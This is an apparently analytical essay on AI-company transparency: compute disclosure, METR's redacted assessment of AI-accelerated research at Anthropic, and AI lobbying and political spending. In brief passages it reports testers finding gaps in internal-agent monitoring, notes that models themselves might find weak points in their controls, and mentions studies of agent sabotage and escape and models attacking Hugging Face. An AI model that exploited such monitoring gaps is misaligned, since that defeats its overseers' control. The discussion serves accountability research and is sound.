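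Outsiders with access have found weaknesses that developers missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States got access to unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. A few examples can't establish how common such weaknesses are, and the companies that let testers in may be more careful than those that don't.

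These tests also weaken the case for publishing everything, since the testers exposed the problems without first giving attackers a working method. But private testing lacks the deadline that makes coordinated disclosure effective. A developer that receives a bad result in confidence can delay the repair, and the public may never learn of the problem. Regulators could let testers publish their main findings after a fixed period, with an extension if the danger remained. None of the three state laws requires developers to restore a redacted passage once the reason for redacting it no longer applies.

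## What rivals learn from disclosures about compute and internal AI use

A rival may gain a lot from knowing how much computing power a developer used to train a model, though an attacker gains little. Regulators want the figure because a company can calculate it before training starts, and because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. How a company divides its computing power also indicates what it is working on. If it moves half its chips from serving customers to running research experiments, it is probably trying to build a stronger model quickly.

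### The federal rule of 2023 and its repeal

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department. A company had to report any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also had to report how it protected the model against theft, who held the weights, and how the model had performed in adversarial tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

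The reports required by President Biden's executive order went to officials, not the public. The reporting threshold was about five times the training compute that the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, so at first the requirement mostly covered plans for future models. Companies calculated the figures themselves. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on plans for the next six months, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

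No federal duty has replaced the earlier federal reporting requirement. The state laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but don't require companies to report how much computation they used. The EU AI Office can demand that figure from American companies for models they sell in Europe, while US federal officials may have to rely on companies to disclose it voluntarily.

### What one figure reveals

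Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Roughly two are used to compute the model's prediction, and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. If *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, then *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Suppose a developer reports training a model on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens with 3 × 10^26 operations. A rival can divide the number of operations by six times the number of tokens to estimate that the model has about 2 × 10^12 *active* parameters, the ones it uses for any given token. Many large models have several times more parameters in total, so the rival still doesn't know the model's full size. But it can estimate the cost of running the model, because producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 4 × 10^12 in this case. It can then compare that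 cost with the developer's prices to guess the profit margin.

The compute figure is less useful to rivals without the number of training tokens, but other public documents can help them estimate it. If the developer's EU training summary puts the dataset at over 10 trillion tokens, the model must have fewer than 5 × 10^12 active parameters. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Following this rule would give about 1.6 × 10^12 parameters and 3.2 × 10^13 tokens. Many developers don't follow it, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

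The formula is also less reliable for recent models. The state laws count all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If later training used a third of the 3 × 10^26 operations, the initial training used only 2 × 10^26, and the estimate falls to about 1.3 × 10^12 active parameters.

Outsiders already estimate training compute without official figures. Epoch AI often calculates it from the hardware used. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. If the number of chips is a guess, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Rivals run similar clusters and hire each other's staff, so they can probably make better estimates than Epoch AI.

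For a model already on sale, publishing the compute total mostly replaces a rough estimate with an exact figure. Publishing plans for a training run is riskier, because a company that learned of a rival's huge run six months in advance might cut its own testing short to release first. The race models describe this danger, and Biden's rule limited it by keeping the reports confidential.

### Models at work inside the company

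Training compute also reveals little about how a company uses a finished model. Developers now use their best models, sometimes long before public release, to write code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about any model they use for such work, including those already released.

| Subject | Example of what to disclose | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
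|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; internal models' share of the company's internal computing | How fast the company's private abilities are growing | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | The tasks, how long models work unsupervised, and how many of their changes an expert reviews | How much damage a mistake could do | Rivals learn its working methods |
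| Safety measures | How it monitors the models and has tested the monitoring | Whether the controls are likely to work | Attackers, or the models themselves, may find weak points |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, and how staff raise concerns | Whether insiders could misuse the models | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to publish |

They suggest several ways to reduce these drawbacks. A developer could tell regulators at once which family a new internal model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish relative figures. If a company used 50 million chip-hours for research experiments last year and 90 million this year, it could publish an index that rises from 100 to 180. Officials would see the increase without rivals learning the size of the budget. This protection is fragile because a rival that learns either absolute figure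 can calculate the other.

If even a relative figure might intensify a race, Charnock and colleagues would send it only to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. They want new reports every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly.

They also pick out four questions that offer the most benefit for the least burden and risk. The questions are which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. None of the four is about compute, so a regulator that had to give something up could drop the compute figures, which rivals most want, and still learn a great deal about safety.

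Companies already publish some of this information. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A rival learns little from this that it couldn't learn by trying a coding model itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, and that a company might understate its risks if nobody could check.

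### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later that year, Anthropic allowed a much closer check, in which METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free during the work. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

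METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team agreed with the central estimate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

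METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is a serious problem for compute reporting, because an official who watched only compute figures would have missed the acceleration.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it told the evaluators that it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

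Readers can examine the benchmark evidence, which supports some acceleration but leaves its size very uncertain. Because of the redactions, they have much less evidence about AI's role. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check that either.

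### What rivals could still work out

The published conclusions are useful to competitors even without the redacted evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts, used the published conclusions to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If capability is growing twice as fast as before but compute isn't growing any faster, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra puts this at roughly two to three times the old rate. Progress in efficiency depends in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder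 to find as research advances.

Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's calculation rests on simple assumptions, so the two numbers may agree by coincidence. Still, a rival that was unsure whether to devote more of its computing power to automated research has learned that doing so appears to be worthwhile. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, and Anthropic accepted that hazard when it let METR publish the conclusion.

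The redacted details could help rivals more. A competitor that saw an estimate of how much each algorithmic improvement had contributed, for example, would know where to put its researchers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

If McCandlish is right, publication would reduce Anthropic's lead and could also speed up a race that many people consider dangerous. The company would have a reason to redact whether it cared mainly about profit or about safety, so readers can't infer its motive from the redactions alone.

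### The August risk report and the share sale

Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, raises a different problem. In it, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

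In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public wording understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

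Fear of helping rivals can't justify the difference in wording. Cotra explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company reaches an important threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The public would have learned from "roughly two" that Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached that threshold, and competitors would have gained almost no extra information.

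Anthropic gave investors a clearer warning. Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing the main risks to its business. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

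Securities law gives a company a strong reason to be frank. If a filing leaves out something important and the share price falls when the truth emerges, investors can sue, and the company may have to pay even if it made an honest mistake. If a company raises $20 billion and the shares lose 10% because of an omission, the claims could reach $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

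But the filings are weak evidence that investor protection law led to the disclosure. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic might have been reluctant to contradict them five days later, whatever the law required. Securities filings also have to cover risks to shareholders, which aren't always the same as risks to the public. A developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to file them.

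### Who can check a redaction

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. This is a safeguard because readers know roughly what they are missing, but METR couldn't overrule the redactions. It recorded Anthropic's reason for them without endorsing it.

METR hasn't always examined what a company leaves out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the evaluators had not reviewed whether excluding that evidence was appropriate. But when METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, it read the unredacted text and included a summary of the redactions.

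Confidentiality doesn't always damage an assessment this badly. In a pilot that same spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk of AI agents escaping control inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference may lie in the subject. Rivals want to know what makes research faster, but learning whether another company's agents misbehave seldom helps them train a better model.

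Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full text of the November assessment. White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding the text "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

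Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons not to publish something don't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so giving it a copy would help a rival only if someone leaked it. A leak is possible, since committees have members from several parties and staff who may not be used to protecting technical secrets. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members read the text on its premises, as the Illinois law lets developers do with auditors.

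*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published nine days before Byrne's first letter, lists the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models among the gaps in British regulation. In the United States, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The state AI laws are unlikely to help, because METR's assessment isn't among the documents they require, so their rules on explaining redactions and keeping the original text probably don't apply to it.

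Anthropic could make its redactions easier to check later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full text and the date it will release that text, as it did for the flaws that Mythos found. Technical secrets lose their value as rivals catch up, which should happen sooner if the whole industry is moving faster. But faster progress also leaves less time to act on the information, so a one-year delay that would have been reasonable in 2024 might now be too long.

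### Reviewers who depend on the company

Confidential access for outside reviewers is the obvious compromise between publication and secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators got company equipment and office space, but that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

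Anthropic required that evaluators not own its shares, but a reviewer can depend on a company without owning any of it. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But it leaves one of the most useful compute figures unchecked, and it shows that Anthropic could decide which questions its reviewers got to answer.

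Anthropic also offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined. METR disclosed the offer and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Despite these pressures, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August wording and revealed how much evidence the company had removed. This is good evidence that a reviewer in this position can criticise its host. But outsiders can't see criticisms a reviewer softened or left out to keep its access.

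Every additional reader of confidential material also adds a risk of leaks, and evaluators are small organisations that hold secrets from several competing companies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

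This kind of theft is less likely if reviewers work on the company's own equipment, because the data needn't leave the building. However, the company can then see what the reviewers look at. That may be worth accepting for the most sensitive training details, but a reviewer investigating whether managers ignored a warning needs more privacy.

At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such checks compulsory. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that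 an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

The charge has some merit, because a company with thousands of staff can host evaluators and write risk assessments more easily than a small competitor can, and Anthropic already does both. But the waiting period would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and exempting small developers would remove much of the large companies' advantage.

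Who controls publication is a better test of whether such a law would serve the public. In the same week that Amodei called for evaluators inside laboratories, Anthropic refused to show Parliament the evidence its own evaluators had relied on. If companies kept the final say over redactions, compulsory evaluators could make them more credible without letting outsiders check whether they deserved it. Lawmakers could instead let an official with access to the full text decide whether each redaction was necessary, and the company could appeal.

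## Lobbying and political spending records

Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is hard to judge without knowing what AI companies ask lawmakers for. Laws in the United States and Europe already make companies disclose part of their lobbying and political spending. This information poses almost no security risk, because knowing which side a company took on a bill doesn't help anyone build a weapon, break into a server or copy a training method. The usual reasons for withholding a test result therefore don't apply, and the main remaining objections concern donors' privacy and freedom of association.

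### What each record requires

| Record | What the filer discloses | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying report (quarterly) | Total spending, issues and bills, bodies contacted, lobbyists' names | Positions, amendments requested, spending on each bill |
| California lobbying report (quarterly) | Payments to lobbyists, state bills and agencies lobbied | Positions and amendments requested |
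| New York lobbying reports (several a year) | Fees and expenses, bills, officials lobbied, and some groups' large donors | Positions and amendments requested |
| EU Transparency Register (updated yearly) | A spending range, EU laws of interest, memberships of associations | Exact spending, positions |
| Federal election filings by super PACs | Donors of more than $200, spending for or against each candidate | Who funds a nonprofit donor, what donors expect in return |

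A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. An ordinary PAC faces tighter limits. Anthropic set up an ordinary PAC in April 2026, and employees can give it at most $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Matching a single $25 million gift to a super PAC would take maximum contributions from 5,000 employees.

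Federal lobbying rules also define "lobbyist" narrowly. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time working for a client on lobbying usually doesn't count, so a chief executive can visit a senator without being named in any lobbying report.

### One company's federal report

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is fairly detailed for a document of its kind. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that the company spent $1.97 million, up from $1.56 million in the first quarter. Its total for the half-year exceeded its total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Seven named lobbyists worked on seven issue areas and contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Anthropic listed 12 numbered bills, along with the annual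 defence and budget legislation.

A careful reader can learn a little more. For example, Anthropic listed the White House among its contacts on labour issues but not on health care. One entry on Pentagon procurement, "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", will mean very little to anyone who hasn't followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The form doesn't require Anthropic to state its position on a bill. Anthropic's entry for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act reads "matters related to Artificial Intelligence", and its entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act reads "matters related to export controls and distillation" (training one model on another's outputs). A company that wanted tighter controls on chip exports could file the same words as one that wanted looser controls. Anthropic has publicly argued for strict controls and the chipmaker Nvidia has argued against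 them, but readers have to learn that from speeches and news stories.

The form also gives a single total for all seven issue areas. Anthropic might have spent $20,000 on export controls or $1 million.

Other companies disclose less. In one issue area of its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI listed only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", without naming a bill. Federal law requires bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives companies considerable discretion to omit them.

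Even the totals can differ between sources. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group's news division, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but by Stan's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic reported $3.17 million between them and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the three companies' own reports can't add up to much more than $5.1 million. A likely reason is that outside lobbying firms file separate reports for the same clients, and people count these differently. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, so the specialist AI companies are still not the biggest spenders.

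### Associations and nonprofits

Google took no public position on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, signed a coalition letter opposing the bill. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) records that the association also asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Google may have requested, tolerated or disagreed with this campaign, and no register would show which.

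A trade association files its own federal lobbying reports. It has to name any company that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps direct it, but it can often avoid naming the company in its reports by listing its members on its website. Suppose 40 companies pay an association $30 million in dues and it spends $6 million on lobbying. The public can see the $6 million and the 40 names, but not that one company paid a third of the dues and drafted the association's letters.

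These groups are a normal part of how the industry operates. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

Nonprofits can hide the source of money altogether. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC discloses the group's name, but the original donors usually remain hidden.

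Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safety rules, are public mainly because the company announced them. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the group as backing congressional candidates. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money not be spent on elections.

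Both descriptions can be accurate, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $10 million from ordinary donors and needs $10 million for research and lobbying. If a company gives the group another $10 million that can't be spent on elections, the group can use that gift for research and lobbying and spend the donors' money on elections. The company has kept its promise, and the group has $10 million more for campaigns. Only the group's full accounts would show whether this happened.

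### The 2026 election groups

Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and national rules that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First.

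According to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined AI and cryptocurrency spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. The remaining $80 million or so is consistent with the tracker's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, since both come from White's work.

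Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the election. That figure counts money given, while the $79 million counts money spent on particular seats. Leading the Future, for instance, still had just over $20 million when the election ended. The difference between the two figures is therefore not an estimate of hidden spending.

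Most of the money went into the primaries, and much of that into one race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who also lost.

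Political spending records can reveal a donor's preferences better than lobbying reports do. A network that spends $8.1 million to defeat a candidate who helped write an AI safety law, for example, fairly clearly opposes that law. But the filings don't show what winning candidates promised, or whether a legislator who received no money changed a vote for fear of similar spending against them.

Political spending records can also obscure where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. A corporation's name is of little use to readers if the corporation is a few months old and nobody knows who runs it.

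California requires some companies that sponsor political committees to identify their owners. When an OpenAI company sponsored a state committee on children's AI safety, its filing (OpenAI, 2026) named OpenAI Global, LLC, as its 99% owner, and Microsoft and OAI Corporation as that owner's members. Federal rules could require the same disclosure from any recently formed company that handles large sums for a super PAC.

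### Who changed SB 53

Two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September 2025, removed many of the bill's stronger provisions, including higher fines, outside audits and broader protection for whistleblowers. The first round came from the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills may proceed. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, who had requested which changes, he could not recall many of the details. A spokesperson later wrote, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

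Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions of the bill. Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association, and Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" before it endorsed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. The final text limited whistleblower protection to employees responsible for critical safety risks.

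Companies objected to the bill, and lawmakers then amended it in ways they favored. This is good evidence that lobbying had some effect, but it doesn't show which company obtained which change. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so lawmakers may have made some of the amendments to get him to sign this one. One amendment made the law stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

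OpenAI opposed SB 53, but its specific requests are unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against the bill, and The Next Web also describes it as a law OpenAI once opposed. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, arguing that the state should treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as compliant. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, the letter didn't mention the bill by name. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reported that OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, an Encode lawyer who had worked on the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

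Outsiders still can't tell which amendments OpenAI asked for, if any. Much of the industry was similarly discreet. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, whereas a year earlier they had attacked the previous bill in newspaper articles.

### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

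OpenAI may simply have learned from the attack. Its proposal addresses the kind of failure it had just experienced, and it had already accepted some of the burden. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Those costs also suggest a self-interested motive for the proposal. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" by imposing costs that OpenAI can afford and smaller developers can't. OpenAI had made much the same point in its letter a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The request could also improve the company's image after an embarrassing incident.

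SB 53 weakens the argument about smaller competitors, because most of its duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. New duties would affect start-ups only if they applied below that threshold. Developers just above it would have more reason to object. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and a rule can prevent accidents even if it helps the company that proposed it.

OpenAI's wider political strategy is consistent with either explanation. The company calls it "reverse federalism", in which states should adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. Brockman has donated, as an individual, to a network that wants a national rulebook to replace state laws. Whether the two aims conflict depends on how strict the national rules would be.

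The wording OpenAI gave to legislators would be better evidence than its public post. A duty to copy the monitoring system OpenAI had just built would favour the company much more than a duty to achieve the same result by any method. Companies don't have to include such wording in their California lobbying reports.

### What leaks and records requests revealed

Outsiders have sometimes obtained lobbying documents under freedom-of-information rules. In June 2023, *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022 and that the European Commission had released under such rules. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk under the planned AI Act. By the time *TIME* published the paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation.

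The European Parliament's version of the Act didn't classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI wanted this result, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for something similar, so OpenAI's paper is good evidence of its position but weak evidence of its influence. The paper let readers compare the company's public statements with its private request, which an entry in the Transparency Register wouldn't have done. The comparison doesn't prove hypocrisy, since a company can want regulation in general and object to a particular clause.

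The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied New York Governor Kathy Hochul to align the RAISE Act with California's SB 53. City & State New York then reported on a leaked draft amendment that Hochul had sent legislators, which replaced their whole bill with text taken almost word for word from the California law. The sponsors resisted and kept some stricter terms, but the maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million in the legislature's bill to $3 million.

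Records requests don't always produce the documents requested. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the California legislature for documents on SB 53, it received letters that organisations had sent to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The legislature relied on an exemption that allowed it to withhold those records but didn't require it to.

### Possible reforms

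Legislators could require companies to state their position on each bill in their lobbying forms. Lobbyists in Iowa already have to declare whether a client is for, against or undecided. This would take little work, and it would have made OpenAI state its position on SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill. But companies often support a bill only if one clause is removed, and a cautious company could say it was undecided on every bill.

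Disclosing the text that lobbyists supply would therefore reveal more. A rule could require a company that gives a legislator proposed wording to file a copy within, say, ten days. Since 2023 the European Parliament has required members who lead work on a law to list the outside groups that gave them input, but not the wording those groups proposed. Legislators need technical help from companies that understand AI systems, and a filing rule might make that help less frank or move it from documents to telephone calls. The rule would still cover formal drafts, which are the easiest to copy into a bill.

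Association dues should be even easier to disclose. Under US tax law, companies generally can't deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying, so associations normally tell members what that share is. A company could publish the figure with almost no effort, along with any major issue on which it disagreed with the association.

A Securities and Exchange Commission rule could also give investors a yearly account of a company's political spending, including gifts to nonprofits, but Congress has repeatedly used budget laws to stop the agency from finishing one. Such a rule would become more relevant to AI as OpenAI and Anthropic move towards selling shares to the public, but it wouldn't cover personal gifts from executives and investors, such as those from Brockman and Andreessen.

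Disclosure would let voters see a $25 million donation, but it wouldn't limit the amount. Campaign Legal Center supports stronger transparency rules but doesn't think they are enough. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited amounts on elections.

### Free association and donor privacy

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced violence and lost their jobs. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the attorney general. California had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to investigate fraud.

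Courts have been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules for lobbying and elections. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), and in *Citizens United* (2010) it supported disclosure of election spending while freeing corporations to spend. In 2009, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the National Association of Manufacturers' challenge to the $5,000 rule for trade associations. A duty to name large corporate funders therefore has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, though a duty to reveal the exact amendments a company requested would be less tested.

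The privacy argument is weak for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but stronger for individuals. An engineer at an AI laboratory who gives $300 to a group campaigning for tougher regulation might reasonably fear an employer's reaction, and OpenAI's subpoena to Calvin shows that companies do take an interest in their critics. A high threshold would address most of this concern. If nonprofits had to name only donors who gave more than $100,000 for political work, they would have to disclose Anthropic's $20 million gifts but not the engineer's $300.

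### Whether such disclosure changes conduct

Research suggests that disclosure deters few political donors. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer, 2016) estimates that greater public visibility led fewer than one donor per candidate to stop giving in state elections from 2000 to 2008. Raymond La Raja (2014) found more reluctance in a survey experiment, in which some people preferred not to make small donations if others would find out. The first study has the advantage of measuring what donors did instead of what they said they would do. Both studies offer a reason to exempt small donors from disclosure, but little reason to exempt large ones.

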